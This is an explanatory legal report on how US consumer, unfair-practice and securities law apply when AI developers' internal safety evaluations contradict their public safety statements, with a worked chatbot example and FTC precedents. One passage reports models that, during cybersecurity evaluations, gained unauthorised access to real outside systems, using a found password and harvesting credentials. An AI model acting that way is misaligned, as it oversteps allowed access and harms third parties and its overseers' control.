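# When internal evaluation results contradict a company's public safety statements

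## Internal test results, public safety claims and the laws that connect them

Companies that build AI systems test them for dangerous behaviour and also tell the public how safe those systems are. A developer may have a test result that shows a serious risk while its website describes the product as safe. No single American statute covers this situation. Consumer protection law, the law of unfair business practices and securities law each cover part of it, and courts worked out many of the rules in cases about older products such as cigarettes and prescription drugs.

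In this report, an *internal evaluation* is a test that a developer runs on its own model or product to measure what it can do and how it fails. An *adverse finding* is an internal result showing a risk or failure that a buyer, user or investor would care about. A *safety statement* is anything a company says publicly about how safe its product is or how it manages risk.

### What the tests produce and who sees the results

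An internal evaluation usually ends in a rate. The developer runs the model on a set of prompts, people or a second model grade the replies, and the share of acceptable replies becomes the score. OpenAI, in an addendum to the system card for its GPT-5 model, reported a score of 0.994 for self-harm on prompts containing images, where 1 would be perfect. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests and safeguards.)

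How the developer sets up the test matters a great deal to the score. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published an unusually full set of results in a post on protecting users' wellbeing, covering the models it had on offer in late 2025. It measured how often Claude responded appropriately to users who brought up suicide or self-harm, and it did so in several ways:

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
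| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One message involving clear risk, no earlier conversation | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation over several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Taking over a real conversation begun by an older model | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The older model looks almost as good as its successors on single messages, but it responded appropriately in little more than half of the scenarios that ran over several turns. Anyone who saw only the single-message results in the top row would have missed most of the difference between the models.

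The rows are not strictly comparable, though. In the longer tests, Anthropic also marked Claude down for refusing too readily or pressing crisis resources too hard, so some of those failures were clumsy rather than dangerous. Anthropic ran the tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives on the company's website.

Part of the gap probably reflects a real weakness. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. Axios's *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations simulated by Transluce,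 a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent.

The developer's own staff see these results first, and some outsiders see them too. Anthropic says in its Transparency Hub that it consults outside specialists and works with independent organisations on evaluations. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's framework for managing severe risks, has separate provisions on publishing and redacting risk reports, choosing external reviewers, and when those reviewers get access. The public sees only what the company releases, unless an outside group such as Transluce repeats the test or a court or regulator forces the company to disclose its files.

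### Where companies make safety statements

Companies make public safety statements in blog posts and system cards. Executives also make them when they testify before Congress and when they answer analysts' questions on listed companies' quarterly earnings calls. A company that wants to sell shares to the public also makes them in the prospectus it gives investors, which describes the business and its risks.

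Anthropic's prospectus contains both safety statements and adverse findings. On the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, Anthropic describes its legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) summarises the filing's more than 90 pages of risk factors, in which Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other parties' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected further credentials and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

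No one in government vouches for the prospectus, and its cover carries a notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, has not judged whether the document is accurate.

Where a company makes a statement matters because it helps show who relied on it. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager may read the company's website but almost certainly not its prospectus. An investor may read both. A single sentence on the website can therefore lead to both a consumer case and a securities case, with different legal tests and plaintiffs.

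### No general duty to publish

American law imposes no general duty on companies to publish every bad test result. The main federal consumer statute, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (in Title 15 of the U.S. Code), outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" but does not require companies to report their tests.

The clearest authority in securities law is the Supreme Court's unanimous 2024 decision in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* According to Justia's summary of the case (2024), the investor Moab accused Macquarie of concealing how IMO 2020, an international limit on sulphur in ship fuel, would affect a subsidiary's business. Moab argued that Item 303, an SEC disclosure rule, required Macquarie to discuss the matter, and that its silence was therefore securities fraud. An appeals court agreed that the suit could go ahead,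 but the Supreme Court disagreed.

The fraud rule at issue, Rule 10b-5(b), forbids false statements. It also forbids leaving out a material fact needed to keep a company's other statements from misleading. The justices read that second ban as covering *half-truths*, which are accurate statements that mislead because of what they leave out. It does not cover a *pure omission*, where the company says nothing about a subject. Investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, even if another rule required the company to speak.

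The rule is partly reasonable, because a large developer runs many tests, many of them preliminary or badly built, and a few produce results that would help someone misuse the model. The drawback is that a company that publishes some of its results takes on a risk that a competitor can avoid by publishing none. How much that matters depends on the other grounds of liability, some of which apply even when a company says nothing.

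### Three ways liability arises

**A false or half-true statement.** The FTC (2025), in an overview of its powers, defines deception as a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a material point, meaning one that would matter to the consumer's decision. The definition does not mention intent, so a marketing department that never saw the adverse finding can still put out a deceptive advertisement.

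**Unfair conduct.** Section 5 also applies to companies that have said nothing untrue. The FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. An adverse finding can be evidence that the injury was likely. Publishing the finding may help the company, since people can more easily avoid a danger they know about, but it is not a complete defence. Some users, who may well include people in a mental health crisis, cannot act on a warning.

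**A specific duty to disclose.** Some statutes and regulations require a company to disclose particular information, and failing to do so is itself a violation. Drug makers, for example, must report serious adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration, and some recent state laws impose reporting duties on AI developers. Securities law also has such duties, and they remain in force after *Macquarie*, in which the Supreme Court noted that the SEC can still prosecute violations of its disclosure rules, including Item 303. According to legal commentary on JD Supra, companies may also be liable for pure omissions under Section 11 of the Securities Act. That section covers registration statements, the filings (such as Anthropic's S-1) that a company makes before it sells shares to the public.

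### Who brings the cases

The FTC enforces Section 5's bans on both deceptive and unfair practices. It can hold its own administrative proceeding or ask a federal court for an injunction. Private litigants cannot enforce the FTC Act, according to *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*, a guide to the agency's powers.

The FTC's main investigative tool in consumer cases is the civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena but can also compel written answers to questions. It can make a company hand over internal evaluations long before any lawsuit. FTC investigations are normally confidential, but on September 30, 2026, the agency confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, as the Associated Press reported in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later, Washenko (2026)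 reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the agency had subpoenaed both companies.

The FTC has less power to take money from companies than to investigate them. A first violation of Section 5 does not carry a fine. The FTC can seek civil penalties when a company breaks an existing FTC order, knowingly breaks an FTC rule, or knowingly does something the agency has already condemned in a litigated case against someone else. To win refunds for consumers after an administrative order, the FTC must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The agency can prove deception without showing what the company knew, but an adverse finding in the company's files may decide whether the company has to pay.

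The SEC enforces the securities laws, including their disclosure requirements. Investors can bring their own suits over false statements and half-truths, but to prove fraud under Rule 10b-5 they must show *scienter*, meaning intent to deceive or extreme recklessness. They look for evidence such as an email telling an executive about a bad test result a week before an earnings call.

State attorneys general sue under their own states' consumer laws. California's Unfair Competition Law is among the broadest, forbidding any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. In November 2026, California used it against OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled the public about its safeguards; OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Many of these state laws also let consumers who have lost money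 sue, which partly makes up for the fact that they can't sue under Section 5.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a company tests how its chatbot handles messages about self-harm. In one internal evaluation, the chatbot responds safely to 990 of 1,000 single messages (99%). In another, 820 of 1,000 conversations of twenty exchanges each (82%) contain no unsafe reply. The company then advertises the chatbot as "safe 99% of the time".

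The advertised figure is accurate. It may even be accurate for the long conversations. Suppose that every reply, early or late, has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe. The chance that all twenty replies in a conversation are safe is then

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

The 1,000 long conversations contain 20,000 replies, of which about 200 would be unsafe, spread over roughly 180 conversations. The chatbot would therefore be safe in 99% of replies and 82% of conversations, even if it got no worse as a conversation went on. With forty exchanges instead of twenty, the share of fully safe conversations would drop to about 67%. It would drop further if the safeguards also weakened with length, as OpenAI has described for ChatGPT.

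The phrase "of the time" does not tell the reader what the company counted. A parent who sees the slogan wants to know how likely a child is to get through a conversation with the chatbot about self-harm without receiving a dangerous answer. The company's own estimate for a long conversation is 82%, so the risk is 18%, eighteen times the 1% that the slogan suggests. The company had both numbers and advertised the one few parents would ask about. The slogan may therefore be a half-truth, though whether it is legally deceptive depends on how a reasonable consumer would understand it.

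Small changes to the facts change the legal position. If the company drops the slogan and makes no safety claims, there is very little basis for a deception case, and a regulator would have to argue that releasing the chatbot in that condition was unfair. If the company prints both figures side by side, as Anthropic did with its real ones, it is no longer telling a half-truth, but a regulator could still argue unfairness. If it repeats "99%" in a prospectus, investors may have a claim of their own. If it never ran the long conversations, it has no adverse finding to hide, but it also has no evidence about how the chatbot behaves after the first message.

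## When a safety claim deceives consumers

Section 5 forbids deceptive practices without defining them. The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement sent to Congress as a letter, with two commissioners dissenting. The FTC (2016) restated the test in an enforcement policy. Under the test, the FTC first determines what the company conveyed, then whether that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and finally whether it was material.

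The hypothetical chatbot from the previous section shows how each step works. The company advertised it as "safe 99% of the time", but only 82% of its long conversations were free of unsafe replies.

### Finding the claim

An express claim is one that a company states outright. An implied claim is one that readers take from an advertisement that never states it. The FTC identifies implied claims by considering the whole advertisement, which phrases sit next to each other, and the kind of claim involved. If the meaning is still in doubt, it turns to surveys, consumer testimony or experts. For example, the label on Listerine mouthwash carried the line "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that the maker had told shoppers that Listerine could prevent and cure colds by killing germs.

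Whether a claim is deceptive depends on its net impression, the message that people take from the advertisement as a whole. A truthful footnote may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. Litton Industries advertised a survey of independent service technicians and disclosed in small print that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorised. The FTC held that the small print did not correct the headline.

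The chatbot slogan's one express claim is true if "the time" refers to replies. The slogan probably makes two implied claims as well. A parent may take it to cover whole conversations, which the longer test contradicts. Readers will also assume that someone measured the 99%, because the figure is so specific. A footnote reading "based on single-message tests" would have the same weakness as Litton's, because the parent would have to find it and then work out why it mattered.

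### Whose reading counts

The FTC has to show that a claim is likely to mislead consumers, but it does not have to produce a customer who was misled. The consumer's interpretation must be reasonable, so companies are not liable for every outlandish misunderstanding. The FTC gives the example of a person who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

If a significant minority of reasonable consumers would take a false message from an advertisement, the advertiser is liable even if everyone else reads it correctly. Suppose the FTC showed the chatbot slogan to 400 parents, and 100 of them took it to mean that 99 conversations in 100 contain no dangerous reply. Pointing out that the other 300 read it differently would not help the developer much, because a quarter of the audience is hard to dismiss as insignificant.

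When a company aims its claims at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand them. Its examples include children, the elderly, and the terminally ill, the last of whom may be especially open to exaggerated promises of a cure. It would judge an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The developer's "99%" might therefore be safe in a technical report, whose readers will look for the test conditions, but misleading on a school poster. A percentage is also too specific to count as the vague praise that the FTC generally leaves alone because nobody takes it seriously.

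### Why safety is nearly always material

The FTC can often presume that a claim is material instead of proving it. It presumes this of express claims, reasoning that companies do not pay to advertise things their customers don't care about. It also presumes materiality for claims and omissions that significantly involve health or safety, and for omissions where the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary customer would need the missing information to evaluate the product. The company may offer evidence to rebut any of these presumptions.

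The developer would have trouble rebutting them. Its slogan is an express claim about safety, and a parent would want to know the 82% figure. It matters little whether the chatbot is free, because the FTC counts information as material if it affects how people use a product. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen, for example, over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. A parent's decision to let a child use a free chatbot would count too.

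### Liability without intent

A safety claim can be legally deceptive even if no one meant to deceive. In *POM Wonderful, LLC, et al. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a case about health claims for pomegranate juice, Judge Srinivasan (2015) wrote for a federal appeals court that liability is strict when the FTC seeks only an order against the conduct, not refunds or penalties. Matthew Tupper, the company's former president, objected that the FTC had not proved he knew the advertisements were misleading. The court held that the FTC did not need to prove this. Tupper was personally liable because he had edited advertising copy and had the authority to decide which advertisements ran.

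Strict liability can apply to advertisers who are far removed from the evidence for a claim. In an earlier case about X-11 diet tablets, the retailer Pay'n Save ran advertisements under its own name, using instructions from the company behind the tablets. The appeals court found no sign that Pay'n Save knew the claims were false or unsupported but still held it liable, according to the opinion published by Justia.

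### Half-truths and silence

The FTC gave its fullest account of omissions in *International Harvester* (*Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, 1984), a decision about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers. Some omissions deceive because they turn an accurate statement into a half-truth. The makers of the tonic Geritol advertised it as a remedy for tiredness, which was true for some buyers, but they didn't mention that it would not help most tired people because they do not lack the iron and vitamins it contains.

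A 1950 case about cigarette advertising is even closer to the chatbot slogan. P. Lorillard defended its advertisements by arguing that they truthfully repeated published test results. The numbers were real, but according to the opinion, which Lumen Learning reproduces, medical experts had testified that the differences in nicotine and tar between brands were too small to affect the smoker. The court sided with the FTC and called telling less than the whole truth a "well known method of deception".

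A company can also deceive by staying silent when the circumstances lead buyers to a reasonable but false assumption. In the FTC's hypothetical example, the maker of an economy car with a top speed of 35 miles per hour would have to disclose that limit, because buyers assume a car can keep up with traffic. A company that offers a product for sale also implies that it is reasonably fit for its purpose and free of gross safety hazards, though not of every improbable danger.

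The FTC does not treat a pure omission, meaning silence that implies nothing in particular, as deceptive, for two reasons. First, consumers may hold mistaken beliefs about almost anything they care about, such as how long clothes last, how much sodium is in canned beans or whether the canner trades with Chile, and a seller who had to correct every such belief would fill its advertisements with disclaimers. Second, a pure omission usually does not reflect a deliberate choice, so the FTC cannot assume that forcing disclosure would do more good than harm. It may still find the omission unfair after weighing costs and benefits.

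Commissioners and judges have not always agreed on when silence is deceptive. The administrative judge who first heard *International Harvester* held that hiding a known safety hazard was deceptive even without any safety claim, citing earlier FTC decisions. The commissioners reversed that part of the ruling because the accidents were rare. *Alberty et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1950) concerned advertisements for tablets, including an iron remedy. The D.C. Circuit held that before ordering an added disclosure, the FTC had to find that silence misled people because of either what the product could do to them or what the advertisement claimed.

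If the chatbot's developer drops its slogan and says nothing about safety, a deception case depends on how dangerous the product is overall. Suppose one conversation in 200 concerns self-harm and 18% of those contain an unsafe reply. That is about one in 1,100 of all conversations, and the developer would argue that a general-purpose assistant with that record is reasonably fit for use. The argument is much weaker if the developer sells the same model as a companion for distressed teenagers, because far more of the conversations will concern self-harm.

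### Evidence before the claim

A developer that never ran the longer test can still violate Section 5 if it advertises a safety rate without adequate evidence. This rule comes from the FTC's 1972 decision about Un-Burn, which Pfizer claimed would anaesthetise the nerves in sunburned skin (Armstrong, *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s*). The FTC announced that a company needs a "reasonable basis" before it makes an advertising claim. Soon afterwards, the law journal note *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* stressed that a company without one breaks the law even if its claim turns out to be true. Cas Hobbs, who helped draft the decision as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, recalled that it shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases.

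Hobbs also recalled that the decision rested on unfairness. The FTC later treated the same conduct as deceptive too, since people who read an objective claim assume that the company has grounds for it. In its policy statement on substantiation, which is the evidence a company must hold before making an objective claim, the FTC (1984) listed the considerations that determine how much evidence is enough. Lawyers call them the Pfizer factors:

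- the type of product
- the type of claim
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

Most of these factors count against a developer that relies on single-message tests alone. A false assurance about self-harm could contribute to a death. Longer tests cost a large developer little, and Anthropic and Transluce have both run them, which suggests specialists think they matter. The benefit of a truthful claim counts in the developer's favor, because an honest safety rate would help a parent choose between chatbots, and parents would lose that help if the standard were too strict for anyone to publish a rate. In practice, according to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most health and safety claims need "competent and reliable scientific evidence", such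 as tests or studies.

A company that says it has a particular kind of evidence must have that kind. If it advertises that "tests prove" something, the FTC expects it to have tests that do so. If it says only that a benefit is "medically proven", its evidence must be good enough to satisfy the relevant scientific community. Lawyers call these *establishment claims*. An *efficacy claim* says that a product works without suggesting that science has shown it. Whether the proof exists matters to buyers in its own right. In a 1965 case against Colgate-Palmolive, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company deceives television viewers if it lets them believe they are watching a real test when they are watching a mock-up.

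"Safe 99% of the time" is arguably an establishment claim, because the number suggests a test. If the developer wrote "tests prove our chatbot is safe for conversations about self-harm", that would clearly be one, and the single-message test would not be enough to support it. The contrary result weakens the evidence for the claim, and it is also a fact that the developer left out.

The developer also could not dismiss the difference as chance. With 1,000 trials in each test, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points around the 99% figure and 2.4 points around the 82% figure.

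### Pomegranate juice and the studies POM left out

POM Wonderful sold pomegranate juice and supplements. By 2010 the company, its owners and an affiliate had spent more than $35 million on research, sponsoring over a hundred studies at 44 institutions. Some of the results were encouraging. Three of the studies measured the thickness of the artery wall in the neck, an indicator of plaque, and Srinivasan set out their results in the court's opinion:

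| Lead researcher | Patients | Comparison | Length | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviram (published 2004) | 19 | 10 drank juice, 9 did not; no placebo | 1 year | Thickness fell by up to 30% with juice and rose 9% without |
| Ornish (completed 2005) | 73 | Juice or placebo, assigned at random | 1 year | No statistically significant difference |
| Davidson (completed 2006) | 289 | Juice or placebo, assigned at random | 18 months | No statistically significant difference |

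POM went on advertising the study of nineteen people. In a summer 2007 newsletter, the company promised a "30% decrease in arterial plaque". In 2008 and 2009 it spent $1 million on seventy newspaper and magazine advertisements based on Aviram's findings, without mentioning Ornish's or Davidson's. POM also delayed publication of Davidson's study, which did not appear until 2009.

The Davidson study did provide some evidence that, among patients with high triglycerides and low levels of "good" cholesterol, those who drank POM's juice had thinner artery walls. But the difference was between 4% and 9%, far short of 30%, and the researchers had not planned to look at those groups. They warned that searching the data afterwards raises the risk of a false positive.

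POM also reported results selectively within single studies. In Padma-Nathan's study of erectile dysfunction, 53 men drank juice for four weeks and a placebo for four weeks, and rated the effects in two ways. On a single question that researchers had not validated, 47% reported improvement with juice and 32% with placebo. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the juice had no effect, was 0.058, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold. On the validated fifteen-question scale the p-value was 0.72, which is no evidence of an effect. POM advertised the result from the single question, describing the difference between 32% and 47% as a "50% greater likelihood" of improvement. That is roughly right as a ratio, but it sounds more impressive than a difference of fifteen percentage points.

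In a study of 46 men with prostate cancer, a blood marker that tracks tumour growth was doubling every 15 months at the start and every 54 months by the end. But the study had no control group, and all the men had already undergone treatment. Pantuck, who led the study, noted that surgery or radiation commonly slows the marker whether or not patients drink juice, but POM left that out of its press release.

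In 2010 the FTC brought a complaint against POM over 43 advertisements and promotional items. It eventually found 36 of them misleading, and the appeals court upheld its findings of liability in 2015. The court agreed that POM had claimed that its products treat, prevent or reduce the risk of disease, or had implied that science had shown this. Experts in cardiology and urology would require at least one randomised, controlled human trial to support such a claim. POM had described some of its results as "promising" or "preliminary", but the FTC thought that these adjectives put a positive spin on the studies instead of warning readers about their limits. When POM objected that trials are expensive, the court replied that an advertiser who cannot afford one may make a weaker claim and clearly disclose the limits of the evidence.

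POM won one point. The FTC had ordered it to support any future disease claim with two randomised trials, and the court reduced the requirement to one on free-speech grounds.

The comparison with AI testing is close but limited. POM's negative heart trials were larger and better designed than the study it advertised, and medical researchers broadly agree on what makes a trial good, whereas AI researchers have no equally settled standard. A developer would have a much stronger defence than POM had if its adverse finding came from a rushed pilot and its favourable result from a careful test. It would also have a stronger defence if the two tests measured different things and it said so. POM was liable because it kept advertising the good result after it had the bad ones, not simply because it kept a bad result to itself.

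### When the bad result arrives later

Suppose the developer runs its single-message test in January and starts advertising the 99% figure in February. In April, the longer test yields 82%.

A charge of inadequate substantiation against the February advertisements depends on the evidence the developer had before running them. If the single-message test was a reasonable basis for the claim then, the April result does not change that retroactively. If it was not, the developer was already in violation, and the April result only makes the violation easier to see.

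A charge that the claim was false or misleading is different because the date of the evidence is irrelevant, as the FTC noted in its 1984 statement. The FTC could use the April test to show that the slogan misled people in February, when the developer did not yet know the 82% figure. Because liability is strict, ignorance would not be a defence against an order to stop using it. The developer's best reply might be that it had updated the model between February and April, so the test measured a different product.

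The developer's position gets worse if it keeps advertising in May. It now needs a reasonable basis that takes the April result into account, and it has a fact in its files that makes the slogan a half-truth. POM's advertisements after 2006 had the same problem. The law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) recommends that companies ask whether they have a process for monitoring new research that may affect their evidence. For an AI developer, that means checking old web pages and advertisements whenever a new evaluation comes in.

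If the developer had advertised without any test and later found that the claim was true, it would still have broken the law. The FTC might decide not to bring a case, or might ask for a narrower order. It might also use the later evidence to judge whether gaps in the earlier evidence mattered. But it does not let companies justify a claim entirely with evidence they gathered after making it.

Taking the slogan down does not undo its effect on people who have already signed up. The FTC holds that a company may violate the law if it makes first contact with a buyer through deception, even if the buyer later learns the truth. Existing users also keep deciding how to use the chatbot, and the FTC's authority over deception covers those decisions too. It is less clear whether the developer must contact these users, but leaving them with an impression it now knows to be wrong is a risk.

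### How state laws differ

Every state has its own consumer protection statute. Many resemble Section 5, but the differences can decide who wins a case about an adverse finding.

Some statutes make knowledge part of the violation. California's False Advertising Law covers statements that a company knew, or with reasonable care should have known, were untrue or misleading. The state's Unfair Competition Law does not require this for a claim that the public was likely to be deceived. In New Jersey, a company can be liable for a misstatement without knowing that it was wrong, but it is liable for an omission only if it knowingly concealed a material fact and intended others to rely on the concealment. A lawyer there would need to know who had read the 82% result to challenge the failure to mention it, but not to challenge the 99% slogan as a misstatement.

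States also differ on whether consumers who sue must prove reliance, meaning that they believed the claim and acted on it. Texas requires this proof in consumer suits over deceptive statements. New York's highest court held in *Stutman v. Chemical Bank* (2000) that consumers suing under the state's general deception statute do not have to prove reliance, though they must show that the deception caused their injury. In California, a person who brings a class action for fraud under the Unfair Competition Law must have relied on the claim, but the other members of the class do not have to prove that they did. State attorneys general can generally sue without finding anyone who relied on a claim.

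The FTC's substantiation rule does not always apply in private suits. A California appeals court held in *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003) that private plaintiffs must prove an advertising claim false or misleading, not just show that the company lacked evidence for it. Certain public officials can demand to see the evidence. If the chatbot's developer had never tested long conversations, the FTC could sue it for using the slogan without evidence. A parent suing in California would have to prove that the chatbot was less safe than advertised, and might need to pay for the test the developer skipped.

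Whether a consumer paid for the product affects who may sue. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and Texas limits its private remedy to people who sought or acquired goods or services by purchase or lease. A parent who paid for a subscription because of the slogan has a plausible claim in either state. If the child used the free version, the parent may have no claim under those statutes, even if the child got the dangerous answer, and may have to rely on the attorney general to act.

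## When conduct is unfair even though nothing false was said

If a developer never mentions safety, the FTC has little to challenge as deceptive. It can still challenge the developer's conduct as unfair, but it must prove more. Under Section 5, in the U.S. Code (2018), the agency must show that the conduct causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

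The test is narrow because Congress once thought the FTC had gone too far. *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), a decision by the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, recounts the history. In 1964 the FTC listed three factors for judging unfairness, one of which was whether a practice was immoral or unethical. In 1978 it tried to use unfairness to ban all advertising aimed at children. Congress refused to fund the agency, which shut down for several days. In 1980 the commissioners told two senators in a letter that they would drop the immorality factor and concentrate on consumer injury. Congress put their injury test into the statute in 1994 and added that the FTC may use public policy as evidence of unfairness but not as the main basis for finding it. So the FTC cannot win just by showing that a company behaved badly in keeping a test result to itself.

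### What an adverse finding can prove

An adverse finding can show that injury is likely before anyone gets hurt. In its 1980 letter, the FTC ruled out trivial and speculative harms but included small harms to many people and significant risks of concrete harm. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 18% of test conversations, the risk is no longer speculative. But the test doesn't measure how often such answers lead to injury, so the FTC would need other evidence of that. The FTC also doesn't ordinarily treat emotional distress alone as a substantial injury, so it would have a weaker case over a chatbot that upsets people than over one that helps them hurt themselves.

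The finding also helps show that users could not avoid the danger, because the company knew something they did not. The FTC's letter gives the example of sellers who withhold critical performance data, or never generate it, so buyers cannot compare products. Buyers could in theory hire experts to test everything they use, but the FTC accepts that this may cost too much.

The same files may contain a proposed fix and an estimate of its cost. If a fix or a warning was cheap, the company will struggle to explain how consumers benefited from going without it. It could argue that the fix would have made the product less useful. The FTC also considers wider burdens, including weaker incentives to innovate.

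### The tractors that sprayed fuel

The FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) applied the test to a company that had known of a danger for years. After 1939, International Harvester made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors with the fuel tank above and behind the engine. Gasoline starts to boil at about 95°F, a temperature the tank easily reached in ordinary use, and pressure could build under the cap. If the operator opened the cap, the fuel could boil suddenly and shoot out. In one company test, the jet rose twenty feet and the tank lost seven gallons. The fuel could burn the operator even if it did not catch fire, and sparks or a hot engine could ignite it.

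The company began receiving reports of these "fuel geysers" in 1955, and its engineers started testing. The first report of an injury came in 1957. By 1963 the company was defending lawsuits, and the administrative judge concluded that from then on it knew enough to owe operators a warning. The company did not give an adequate warning until 1980.

| Year | What the company did | Why it fell short |
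| --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 | Described the hazard in a bulletin to dealers | Dealers generally did not pass bulletins on to customers |
| 1963 | Told operators, in manuals for new tractors, not to open the cap on a hot or running tractor | Left older manuals unchanged and did not mention geysers |
| 1976 | Put a similar warning on a fuel tank decal | Made only 980 gasoline tractors after 1975 and still did not explain the danger |
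| 1980 | Wrote to about 630,000 customers explaining the hazard and offering a free new cap | The FTC considered this adequate |

The evidence covered more than 90 geysers. Twelve people suffered significant burns, and one of them died. That is an injury rate of less than 0.001% across 1.3 million tractors and more than forty years. The commissioners did not find deception, because the accidents were so rare. They still found substantial injury, since very severe harm to a few people is enough.

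The commissioners then considered whether consumers had benefited from the company's silence. The main possible benefit was lower prices, since companies pass on the cost of warnings. The 1980 campaign cost about $2.8 million, or roughly $4.40 for each customer who was sent a letter and $230,000 for each known burn victim. The commissioners did not calculate these averages and declined to put an exact price on a life. They would not make a company spend millions to prevent "a bruised elbow", but they gave consumers the benefit of the doubt in close cases about safety and found the expense small compared with the injuries that a warning could have prevented. They also noted that a clear warning in the operating manual might have been enough and would have cost less.

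Harvester's best argument was that operators could have avoided every accident by leaving the fuel cap on until the engine cooled, as the manuals had told them to do for years. But some older tractors had no fuel gauge, so farmers opened the cap to check the level, and excess pressure could make the engine sputter as if it were running out of fuel. One farmer testified that he had taken caps off "many, many" times without trouble. Although the farmers may have known the rule, they did not know the reason for it, and the commissioners held that people cannot reasonably avoid a danger unless they understand why the precaution matters.

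Harvester lost, but the FTC issued no order because the company's 1980 campaign had already done everything the agency could have required and the industry had switched to diesel. Harvester also paid no penalty, since a first violation of Section 5 carries no fine.

Commissioner Patricia Bailey agreed that Harvester's silence was unfair but thought it was deceptive too. She objected that earlier cases had never required injuries to reach a minimum rate. The majority replied that after forty years of use, the accident rate was the best measure of risk. They added that where the FTC had no such experience, it would rely on the best indirect evidence available. An AI model released three months ago has almost no accident record, so the developer's internal evaluations may be the best evidence of its risk.

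### Limits of the federal test

**Speculative injury.** The billing manager at LabMD, a medical laboratory, had a file-sharing program on her computer that exposed a file containing the personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading online. The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the agency's case against LabMD because it had not shown that substantial injury was likely. The commissioners reversed him, holding that the disclosure itself harmed privacy and that the exposure was likely to cause further harm. The appeals court ruled for LabMD on another ground and did not settle whether the injury was sufficient.

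AI developers can also quote the FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts his 2024 dissent from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury, and that the FTC should not punish the maker of a multipurpose tool because other people might misuse it. The agency later cancelled the Rytr order. But Ferguson has also rejected the idea that companies can blame their AI agents for what the agents do, and the FTC's 2026 investigation followed real security incidents. That investigation covers both the developers and METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

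**Harm to people who are not customers.** Section 5 protects "consumers", even if they bought nothing from the company. LabMD's customers were doctors, but the 9,300 people in the file were patients. In a 1973 settlement with Philip Morris, the FTC objected to how the company gave away razor blades, because small children could get hold of them. Section 5 should therefore also protect a child who uses a parent's chatbot account.

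A company can also be responsible for harm that a third party inflicts. In the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the FTC alleged that hackers broke into a hotel group's systems three times and stole payment card details from more than 619,000 consumers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The court held that a company is not generally immune from liability for foreseeable harm just because someone else caused it more directly. An adverse evaluation result can make such harm foreseeable. It is less certain that the FTC could protect a stranger attacked by someone who planned the crime with a chatbot, because the victim was not using the chatbot or anything connected to it.

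Wyndham argued that it lacked fair notice because nobody had told it which security practices the law required. The Third Circuit replied that the company was entitled to notice of what the statute meant, not of every practice the FTC expected. According to the National Law Review's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham*, the judges called Section 5 "far from precise" but thought companies could tell from it to expect a cost-benefit analysis. The FTC had also published a security guide and brought earlier cases. The court allowed the suit to continue but did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair.

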